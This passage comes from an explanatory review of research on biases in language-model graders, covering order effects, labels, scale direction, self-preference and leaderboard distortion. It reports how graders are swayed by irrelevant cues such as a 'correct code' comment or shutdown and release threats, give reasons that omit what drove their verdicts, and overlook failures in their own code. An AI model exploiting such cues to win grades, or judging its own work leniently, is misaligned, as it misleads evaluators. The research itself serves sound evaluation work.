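Soumik tested order by putting the same answer in both positions, and no grader's score for the first position exceeded 0.04. But graders can easily call identical answers a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. GPT-4o's ties rose from 4% to 21%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 13%. Many verdicts on real answers therefore changed when the order was swapped, though some of these changes may be noise.

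Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%, in either direction, on real MT-Bench pairs. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the graders that had looked neutral on identical answers, had a gap of 12.5 points. Among recent models, the gap ranged from 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8.3 for GPT-5.4. They tested these models with built-in reasoning switched off, and the results might differ with it on.

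The order of the answers tends to matter more when the comparison is hard. When the answers were swapped, the median grader changed its verdict on 9% of pairs in MT-Bench and 17% in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct but often hard to identify. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias, although it was also the most consistent of the graders tested on repeated runs of the same comparison.

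A benchmark can limit the effect of a grader's order preference by randomising the order of the competitors, as GDPval-AA does. Each competitor then comes first equally often, so the preference adds noise to the ranking without favouring any of them.

A reward model scores one answer at a time, but the order of options within a question can still affect its scores. When Fein and colleagues listed four options in a sentence, the newer reward models generally did better if the correct option came first. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between having the correct option first and having it last was 24 points on mathematics and zero on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

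### What debiasing changed

The most successful of Soumik's nine strategies had the grader reason step by step and score five criteria before giving its verdict, then repeat the process with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts disagreed, the result counted as a tie. On MT-Bench, this raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama. Agreement changed by less than a percentage point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Soumik compared strategies with the plain prompt 20 times, and two or three of the gains remain statistically significant after correction for that many tests, depending on the statistical method. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the best result and cost about a fifteenth as much per comparison as Claude.

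The higher agreement did not come from weaker preferences. Under the combined strategy, Claude Sonnet 4's score for markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.76 to +0.74. The preference for longer answers grew in four of the five graders, with GPT-4o's score rising from −0.04 to +0.28.

For some graders, part of the gain came from calling more ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. On LLMBar, every tie is an error because one answer is always better. Swapping the order lowered GPT-4o's accuracy there by 11 points, and the combined strategy lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%.

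Step-by-step reasoning on its own was safer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and reduced its preference for markdown to a score of +0.49, which is still strong.

### Signs of confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before otherwise unchanged answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, reward models picked it 22.6 points less often on average. Designers might reasonably want a direct answer to beat a hedged one when both are correct, but would hardly want this when both are wrong. Yet Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer only 0.7% of the time.

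Reward models also tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model got right without the suggestion, the best model favoured the wrong answer in 24% of cases and the worst in 63%.

Fein and colleagues could remove some of these preferences without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal activations over answers with a feature, subtracted the average over answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents the feature. Before the model computes a reward from an activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along p:

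h_new = h − (p · h) p

Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, while the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. It failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

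### Comments and names in code

A program's correctness doesn't depend on its comments or variable names, so code is a cleaner test than prose. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong program for each problem. They asked graders to judge whether each program was correct without running it, then changed the programs in ways that didn't affect their behaviour.

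The simplest change was adding a comment with the words "correct code". It raised the share of wrong Python programs accepted by GPT-4o from 37% to 49%, and the share accepted by Llama 3.1 70B from 17% to 42%. Comments that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o recognised from 86.5% to 59.8%. Misleading comments are a real flaw, but the graders had to judge only whether the code did the task.

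Replacing variable names with strings of 24 random letters made graders more likely to accept the program in 80% of the settings tested, although people find such names harder to read. Adding many unused functions also raised acceptance. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of wrong programs, up from 36.5%. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that the added length may explain this increase.

The graders already reasoned step by step in these experiments. Asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before grading cut the average shift on wrong programs from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but lowered its accuracy on the unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%. All the graders are now old, and nobody has repeated the full set of experiments on current ones. Benchmarks that can run real tests on the code avoid the problem.

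### The direction of the scale

The numbers on a scoring scale can affect the scores graders give. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven graders the same rubric twice, once with 5 as "excellent" and once with 1 as "excellent". They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, so a grader that followed the descriptions would get the same result both times.

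Graders also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, so the researchers repeated the normal scale and calculated

excess disagreement = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, Gemma 4 31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but matched it 80.8% of the time after the reversal, an excess of 17 points. GPT-5.4 matched its score about as often after the reversal (81.9%), but its excess was only 4 points because it repeated its own score less often (86.2%). Across seven graders and five benchmarks, the excess was positive in 34 of 35 settings. It was usually smallest when graders checked a summary's consistency with its source, and larger for coherence and relevance, which have no outside text to check against.

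In a follow-up with GPT-4o mini, the grader was fairly consistent on each scale but gave different scores on the two. Two reversed runs agreed with each other 87% of the time, nearly as often as two normal runs (90%), while a normal and a reversed run agreed 65% of the time. This suggests that the difference isn't simply due to graders becoming erratic on an unusual scale.

This is weaker evidence of a preference than the format and length tests, because the measure does not show whether scores rose or fell, or for which answers. If the reversal shifts all scores equally, it makes the grader more lenient or strict but does not change the ranking. On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven graders ranked the competing models identically in both directions. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29. Averaging the two directions improved correlation with human ratings in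 13 of 14 settings, mostly by 0.02 or less, but it doubles the cost.

### Labels about who wrote an answer, and when

The next two experiments change only the text around the answer and the scale in the prompt. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up labels to pairs of answers, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. They tested six graders, most of them now two or more generations old, on 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories.

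GPT-4o chose the first explanation 30 points more often when it was labelled "2025" than when it was labelled "1950". The difference was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories and 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Labelling an author as educated or uneducated shifted Qwen3-235B's choices on stories by 74 points. Graders also tended to favour answers labelled as written by a human over those labelled as written by a language model. Labels for gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. *The Silent Judge*, by Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani, found the same preferences for recent and human answers in Gemini 2.5 Flash, using an earlier version of the experiment.

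Some of this is reasonable, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date and a grader cannot know that the label is false. The stories are better evidence of bias, because a story's date has little to do with how well it was written.

Each grader also had to give a brief reason for its choice, and the reasons seldom mentioned the labels. On factual explanations, four of the six graders never mentioned the date in either direction, while Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% and 57% of cases. On stories, those two rates fell to 0% and 5%, although the date still moved both graders' choices by about 30 points.

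### Stated consequences of a verdict

*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a grader becomes more lenient when its prompt describes how its scores will affect the model it grades. Three open-weight graders each labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under each of four prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. The other three stated that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

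On the study's two safety benchmarks, the largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's verdicts on subtly harmful answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It labelled 33.1% of these answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the message about release, a drop of 9.8 points. The message about release should, if anything, have made a careful grader stricter. On MT-Bench, whose questions are not about safety, the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 labelled unsafe fell by 12.5 points with the same message, though that test had only 80 answers.

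The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for each grader and message, but the results in their appendix give averages of about 0.3 to 2.6 points across the two safety benchmarks. The share of answers labelled unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench, but on WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, it fell in 16 and rose in 13.

The experiment also lacks a control message of similar length without any mention of consequences. Promises and threats shifted verdicts in the same direction, so any extra paragraph marked "important context" might have done so too. Gupta and colleagues did not test frontier models, so the result is not direct evidence about the graders that major benchmarks now use.

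One of the three graders wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these texts for words that would show awareness of the consequences, and report no matches. This result is doubtful because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may have missed text. If the result is right, it means only that the reasoning never used the listed words.

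### Why a grader's reasons are weak evidence

A grader's written reason often can't be a record of how it reached its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the chosen answer first and the reason second. A language model writes from left to right, so the grader had already written its choice when it began to explain it. The explanation is a plausible justification for that choice, and plausible justifications for a verdict on two stories mention plot and style, not the date on a label.

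Claude Sonnet 4's gains on LLMBar suggest that reasoning before giving a verdict can influence the verdict. But a two-word comment still changed the verdicts of the code graders, which also reasoned first.

Labels that barely affect a grader's choices can also appear often in its written reasons. On factual explanations, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons and 25% of Gemma 3 27B's, yet swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's not at all. Someone who relied on the written reasons would have overestimated the effect of ethnicity and missed the much larger effect of dates on verdicts about stories.

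More basically, measuring a preference takes verdicts both with and without the feature, but the grader sees only one version at a time. Even a sincere explanation would therefore be a guess about its verdict on the other version. An explanation that cites the label is grounds for running a test, but one that omits it does not show that the label had no effect. The test is to change the label and count how many verdicts change.

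## Preference for the grader's own and related models' answers

Benchmarks often have a grader mark answers that it or another model from the same developer wrote. A grader shows self-preference if it favours its own answers more than their quality justifies. Family preference is the same tendency towards answers from models that share its developer or lineage. Both are harder to measure than a preference for length or markdown, because a researcher can't change who wrote an answer without replacing the whole text.

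### The original claim and the proposed causes

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, and saw each pair in both orders. When two of the models judged the same pairs, the average probabilities they gave to their own summaries added up to more than 1. Quality can't explain this, because if one model's summaries should win 60% of the time, the other's should win 40%, and the two would add up to exactly 1.

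The proposed cause was that models recognise their own writing. When asked which of two summaries it had written, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. The researchers then finetuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose along with recognition. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because both scores come from a choice between the same two summaries, and finetuning also made the models more confident in such choices, which could have changed both scores. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two news collections, the GPT models preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, the swap made no clear difference.

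A simpler explanation for this preference is familiarity. A model tends to assign high probability to its own text. If graders score probable text higher, they will favour their own answers without recognising them, and will also favour answers from other models that write similarly.

Shared training data could have the same effect. Developers often train a new model on answers that a stronger model wrote. If the stronger model later grades the new one, it may reward traits that the new model learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes cases where the grader and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, where one descends from the other, and where both belong to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, graders favoured models trained on data that they or related models had written. This bias is harder to detect than ordinary self-preference because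 the trained model's name may not show where its data came from.

### Separating preference from quality

A strong model may choose its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, slightly undervaluing them compared with the majority verdict of three outside models, which gave them 54.5%. Llama gave them 50.0%, so comparing only Qwen's and Llama's grades would suggest self-preference.

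*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with verifiable answers to separate harmful self-preference, where the grader's own answer is worse, from legitimate self-preference. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favoured their own answers more strongly than weaker models did.

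Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the distinction as a formula. A grader compares its own answers with those of a reference model. Acc is the share of comparisons that the grader's own answer deserves to win. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the probability that the grader votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to win. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when the answer deserves to lose. The grader's total vote for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP, and subtracting the share it deserves gives

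bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The left-hand product is credit the grader gives itself without earning it, and the right-hand product is credit it earned but failed to give. Suppose its answers deserve to win 60% of the time, it votes for half of its losing answers, and it votes for 90% of its winning ones. Then

bias = 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14

The grader votes for itself 74% of the time, 14 points more than it should.

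However, a positive result doesn't prove that the grader favours itself. If a grader picks at random, LSP and ILSP are both 0.5, and the formula reduces to 0.5 − Acc. A poor model that picks at random therefore appears strongly biased towards itself, because its bad answers still win half the time.

Random voting probably explains much of a trend that Chen and colleagues found. In comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, graders' apparent bias towards their own answers fell from 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, to 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. A grader that voted at random would show an apparent bias of about 42 points if its own answers deserved to win 8% of the time, because it would still choose them half the time. When Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed this experiment, they found that the smallest model voted for its losing answers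 49.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random voting.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

To separate self-preference from poor judgment, Roytburg and colleagues took the questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong, or worse than the reference model's. They replaced the grader's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same reference answer, and asked the grader to judge again. The question was as hard as before, but neither answer was the grader's own.

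In the worked example, the grader votes for 50% of its own losing answers. If it also votes for 45% of the other model's losing answers, only 5 percentage points of the 50% are self-preference. Since the grader loses 40% of comparisons, those 5 points add 2 points to its overall rate of voting for itself.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows the results averaged over graders, with each grader weighted equally.

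| Dataset | Graders | Votes for own losing answer | Excess over another model's losing answer (points) | Graders with a significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 | 2 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 | 7 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 8 | 38.4% | +6.6 | 5 |
| WMT19 (translation) | 3 | 32.2% | +4.8 | 3 |
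| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 3 | 35.0% | +11.0 | 3 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 3 | 32.9% | −2.5 | 1 |
| CNN/DailyMail and XSUM (news summaries) | 2 on each | 48.3% | −20.7 | 0 |

On MATH500, the effect nearly disappears. Only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B keep a significant excess, and those results are based on just 24 and 20 wrong answers, respectively. On MMLU, the effect persists in all five Qwen models and in two of the larger Llama models, reaching 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

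The preference reverses for the news summaries, which come from the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for other models' losing summaries about 20 points more often than for their own. This is weak evidence that they undervalue their own work, because GPT-4's summaries were replaced by ones from much newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The newer summaries may have been better, since two summaries that both lose to a third can still differ in quality.

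### What the 89.6% figure measures

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives its headline figure, 89.6%, nearly opposite meanings in the abstract and the introduction. According to the abstract, about half of the earlier findings remain significant and cover 89.6% of the total self-preference, which suggests that most of the effect survives. According to the introduction, uncertainty in the grader accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, which means most of the effect disappears.

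The individual results support the introduction. On MMLU, for instance, Llama 3.1 70B votes for its own wrong answers 46.8% of the time. Subtracting the control leaves an excess of 7.3 percentage points, a reduction of 84.4%. The reduction averages 89.6% across the 50 combinations of grader and dataset outside news summaries, or about 93.5% with the four summary results included.

Averaging the percentages gives a result based on 20 wrong answers as much weight as one based on 2,000. It also lets graders that undervalue their own answers, for which the drop exceeds 100%, offset graders that overvalue theirs. The abstract's "half" matches the 28 of 54 combinations in which the excess remained significant, where it averaged about 10 points. So most of what earlier studies measured was poor judgment, but a substantial preference remained in about half of the combinations.

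The remaining excess could arise because the grader believes the wrong answer, rather than because it wrote it. For example, a grader that would itself answer C to a multiple-choice question when the correct answer is A may vote for any answer that picks C, including its own, and reject another model's wrong answer that picks B. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the grader's own. Averaged over MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, an excess of 8 to 13 points remained for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The other eight graders showed no excess.

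A further check used only replacements from the two models closest to the grader in overall accuracy, in case a strong model's mistakes are more convincing than a weak model's. The excess for the same three graders was then 2 to 8 points, and only the figure for Qwen2.5-72B was distinguishable from noise, by a narrow margin. The researchers did not apply both restrictions together, which would have been the strictest test.

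### Answers of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference on answers of similar quality rather than on wrong ones. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval, and two outside graders, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, with each pair shown in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times.

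The researchers subtracted a baseline from this rate to measure bias. The baseline is how often the model picked one particular answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest bias, at +0.307. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest bias, at −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

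Models that could recognise a clearly better answer were often still biased. Thirteen of the 20 models reliably picked the better answer when the difference in quality was large. Of these 13, six favoured their own answers, four favoured others', and three had little bias in either direction.

The method has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" answers, so some of those pairs probably weren't equal. Second, the baseline can't remove the effect of a model preferring the style it writes in. In a pair of outside answers, either one can serve as the particular answer, so the baseline measures how consistent the model's choices are, not which styles it prefers. A model that both writes and prefers long lists will therefore have higher measured self-preference. This increase still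 counts as self-preference under the usual definition, but it isn't evidence that the model recognizes its own answers.

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the verdict. In four models that favoured their own answers, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average. The bias fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat and by an average of less than 20% in the other three.

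Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before the verdict reduces a grader's self-preference. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. In Roytburg and colleagues' experiments, excess self-preference on MMLU was lower with reasoning for all five graders tested, but on MATH500 it was higher for three of them.

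### The same answer ranked by different models

Another way to control for answer quality is to have different graders judge the same answer. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, did this with eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each question, without being told which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

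All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Poor judgment can produce part of such a gap, but it can't explain why all eight models showed one. Random ranking would usually place a weak model's answers higher than they deserve, but it would lower a strong model's answers. The gap was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, when the models ranked simulated doctor-patient conversations.

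The baseline is other models' judgments, not a gold label. If a model recommends a particular treatment and ranks answers that recommend it higher, its own answer will rank higher whether or not the treatment is right. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a benchmark score depends on which model grades the answers, but weaker evidence about why.

### Self-preference with a rubric

A rubric leaves less room for taste, especially if its criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Pombal, Rei and Martins tested whether such a rubric prevents self-preference. They turned each test in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, into a criterion. Twelve graders judged whether each program passed each test, and the real test results served as the correct answers. The table shows how often seven of the graders marked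 a failed test as passed.

| Grader | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 graders, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was 20 times more likely to miss a failure in its own code than in an unrelated model's. GPT-5 failed few tests, so its own failures were a tiny part of the data, and it could miss them with little effect on its overall accuracy.

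Those few failures may also have been harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's programs with those of three other strong models, using only tests that both programs failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times more likely to miss its own failure than the other model's. The estimates are imprecise because each rests on only 209 to 247 tests, but even the lowest plausible value is about 3. However, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it may misread it again when grading, so it would miss its own mistake but catch another model's.

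Results on the other two benchmarks were weaker. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 graders were more lenient towards their own failures, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference on IFEval than rubric grading did.

HealthBench has no gold labels and its criteria are often subjective, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five graders from different model families as the reference. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points higher than its general leniency or strictness would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The two Llama 4 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 were less likely to overlook failures in their own answers than in those of unrelated models.

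Majority voting reduced the problem but did not remove it. On LiveCodeBench, a committee of five graders was about 4 times more likely to overlook a failure in GPT-5's code than in an unrelated model's, compared with 20 times when GPT-5 graded alone. One reason is that graders often overlook the same failures, and voting can't correct an error that most graders make.

### Related models

Family preference raises the same measurement problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and made sure no model judged its own text. Every family judged every pairing of families on 194 prompts, with the answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments.

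A grader's preference for its own family can be measured by comparing its verdicts on that family's answers with other graders' verdicts on the same answers. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the vote, while the other three graders gave them 54.4%. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. Both graders therefore favored their own family by 7.6 points. The Gemma grader did so by 8.4 points and the Llama grader by 3.4. This measure is better than comparing how often a grader chooses its own family's answers with how often it chooses other families' answers, which also depends on the quality of the answers. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and by that measure the Qwen grader had a bias of 16 points and the Yi grader had none.

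Controlling for length, similarity of style and overall quality did not reduce the effect, nor did adding human verdicts for a subset of the answers. But the human verdicts were noisy, as the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they judged. The graders were also unreliable, reversing their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Awuni and colleagues counted these reversals as ties, which removes the order effect but may also hide some family preference. Their models are now old, and a study of examination answers found no family preference, so the figures may not apply to current graders.

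This experiment also offers the best support for familiarity as a cause. On average, graders gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. When the statistical model included this difference in probability, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. However, a shared style could make a text both more probable and more appealing to the grader, so familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the preference.

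Pombal and colleagues tested nine open models and found less support for familiarity as an explanation. On LiveCodeBench, graders were still about 1.5 times more likely to overlook failures in their own code when the comparison covered only the text they found most predictable. Recognition mattered more. Compared with unrelated models' programs, graders were 1.9 times more likely to overlook failures in programs they recognized as their own, but less likely to overlook failures in their own programs that they didn't recognize. On IFEval, recognition made little difference.

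In Ansari and colleagues' results, naming the author of each answer slightly weakened self-preference, by about 0.09 positions. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the recognition theory. If models favoured answers because they recognised them as their own, naming the authors should strengthen the effect. The models may have identified their own answers already, or seeing the names may have prompted them to be fairer, but hiding names isn't enough to prevent self-preference.

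Changing the text may reduce the bias more. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in the same lively style, and the apparent bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Part of this fall could be an artefact. If rewriting also makes the two models' answers more equal in quality, a grader that often guesses will look less biased, as the coin example shows.

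### What survives the controls

The controls show that a grader's vote for its own bad answer is not always a sign of bias, but they do not rule out self-preference. Graders judge the same answer differently depending on whether they or a related model wrote it, and quality cannot explain that difference. GPT-5 is also more lenient towards its own code when the comparison is limited to tests that both programs failed and uses gold labels that no model supplied.

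It is still unclear whether graders favour answers because they wrote them. A grader and its own answer usually share a style, a set of mistakes and an opinion about what a good answer contains, and no experiment described here has held all of these fixed. The cause makes little difference to a leaderboard, because undeserved points change the ranking either way, but it matters when choosing a remedy. Rewriting all answers in a common style might reduce the effect of a shared taste, but it would not help when a grader repeats its own misreading of a problem.

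A model's self-preference can also vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured other models' answers on AlpacaEval, showed no clear preference on HealthBench, and was 1.8 times more likely to overlook failures in its own code than in an unrelated model's. Testing a grader on one kind of task may therefore not reveal self-preference on another.

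## How a grader's preferences distort a leaderboard

A leaderboard combines thousands of verdicts into one score per model. How far a grader's preference moves a model up or down depends on how strong the preference is, which models it benefits, and how close the models are in score.

### One extra term in the formula

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two models' strengths sets the chance that one beats the other. A grader's preference adds another term to that difference:

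P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + d))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, and d is the extra credit the grader gives A minus the extra credit it gives B. All three are on the logit scale, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance. Most leaderboards fit the formula without d, which makes A's extra credit count as part of A's strength.

Suppose that A and B are equally good, but A comes from the grader's family and d is 0.411. The odds that A wins are e^0.411, or 1.51 to 1, a win rate of about 60%. One unit on the logit scale equals about 174 Elo points, so A appears to lead by 71 points.

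Collecting more verdicts does not remove this bias. The standard error of a win rate p after n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 60%, it falls from about 5 percentage points after 100 comparisons to 0.5 after 10,000, but the win rate stays at 60%. A careful reader might still suspect a tie after 100 comparisons, but after 10,000 a difference that does not exist looks certain.

If B is the better model, the same preference may or may not reverse the order:

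| B's win rate with a neutral grader | B's win rate with this grader | B's true lead, in Elo points | B's reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0 | −71 |
| 55% | 45% | +35 | −37 |
| 60% | 50% | +70 | −1 |
| 75% | 67% | +191 | +119 |
| 90% | 86% | +382 | +310 |

B keeps its place only if it would win more than about 60% of fair comparisons. Its lead shrinks by 71 points either way.

Using several graders weakens the effect of any one grader's preference. If a leaderboard draws each verdict from one of three graders and only one of them favours A, A wins 53% of its comparisons with an equally good model B, a lead of about 24 Elo points. If B's developer also has a grader on the panel, and it favours B just as strongly, the two preferences cancel. Models whose developers have no grader on the panel are then at a disadvantage.

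### Where the 0.411 comes from

The 0.411 figure is an estimate from real MT-Bench results, which Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) refitted in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* with extra terms for family, position and length. Their family term is inside the logistic function, as d is above, so 0.411 is on the logit scale and converts to a 60% win rate. They give no margin of error.

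The estimated effect of position is −0.165, which means that the second of two equal answers wins about 54% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but the table is probably missing a minus sign, because the estimate is exactly in the middle of the interval if the upper end is −0.076. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains about as much (+0.163, interval 0.058 to 0.268).

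In the MT-Bench data, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B mostly appeared first. The preference for the second answer therefore did not average out, and it raised Claude-v1's rating and lowered LLaMA-13B's.

The corrected ranking and the ordinary one have a Kendall's tau of 0.80, which means that about one pair of models in ten changed order. Katoch and colleagues do not list which models changed places, but they report that models affiliated with a provider received the largest upward corrections. This is odd, because removing a grader's favouritism should lower the models it favoured.

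The paper describes the verdicts as GPT-4's. When a single grader supplies every verdict, a bonus for OpenAI's models looks the same as those models being better, so the family term of 0.411 is better read as a plausible size for that bonus than as a measurement of it.

The experiment by Awuni and colleagues avoids this problem because four graders from different families judged the same answers. On average, a grader gave its own family 55.1% of the vote. Each family counts equally in that average, so differences in quality cancel and a neutral panel would average 50%. A 55.1% share corresponds to a lead of about 36 Elo points, half the lead in the example. This may be an underestimate, because reversed verdicts counted as ties.

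### Early evidence on length and style

Leaderboard designers first encountered this problem with answer length. The AlpacaEval benchmark compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. A 2024 revision added a length term to its formula to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's, without changing any individual verdict.

Adjusting for answer length can change which of two models ranks higher. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ranked ten models on AlpacaEval with three graders. By raw win rate, all three graders placed Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. After two kinds of length adjustment, the order of these two models depended on the grader and the method. Other results were more stable. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer answers than the larger Qwen3-235B and beat it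 with all three graders, even after adjustment.

Not every grader needs an adjustment for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen graders and found a strong preference for longer responses in cheap graders and none in frontier ones.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) argued more broadly that graders put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. That year, researchers also topped an automatic leaderboard with an answer that had no useful content.

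### How much the stated criteria explain

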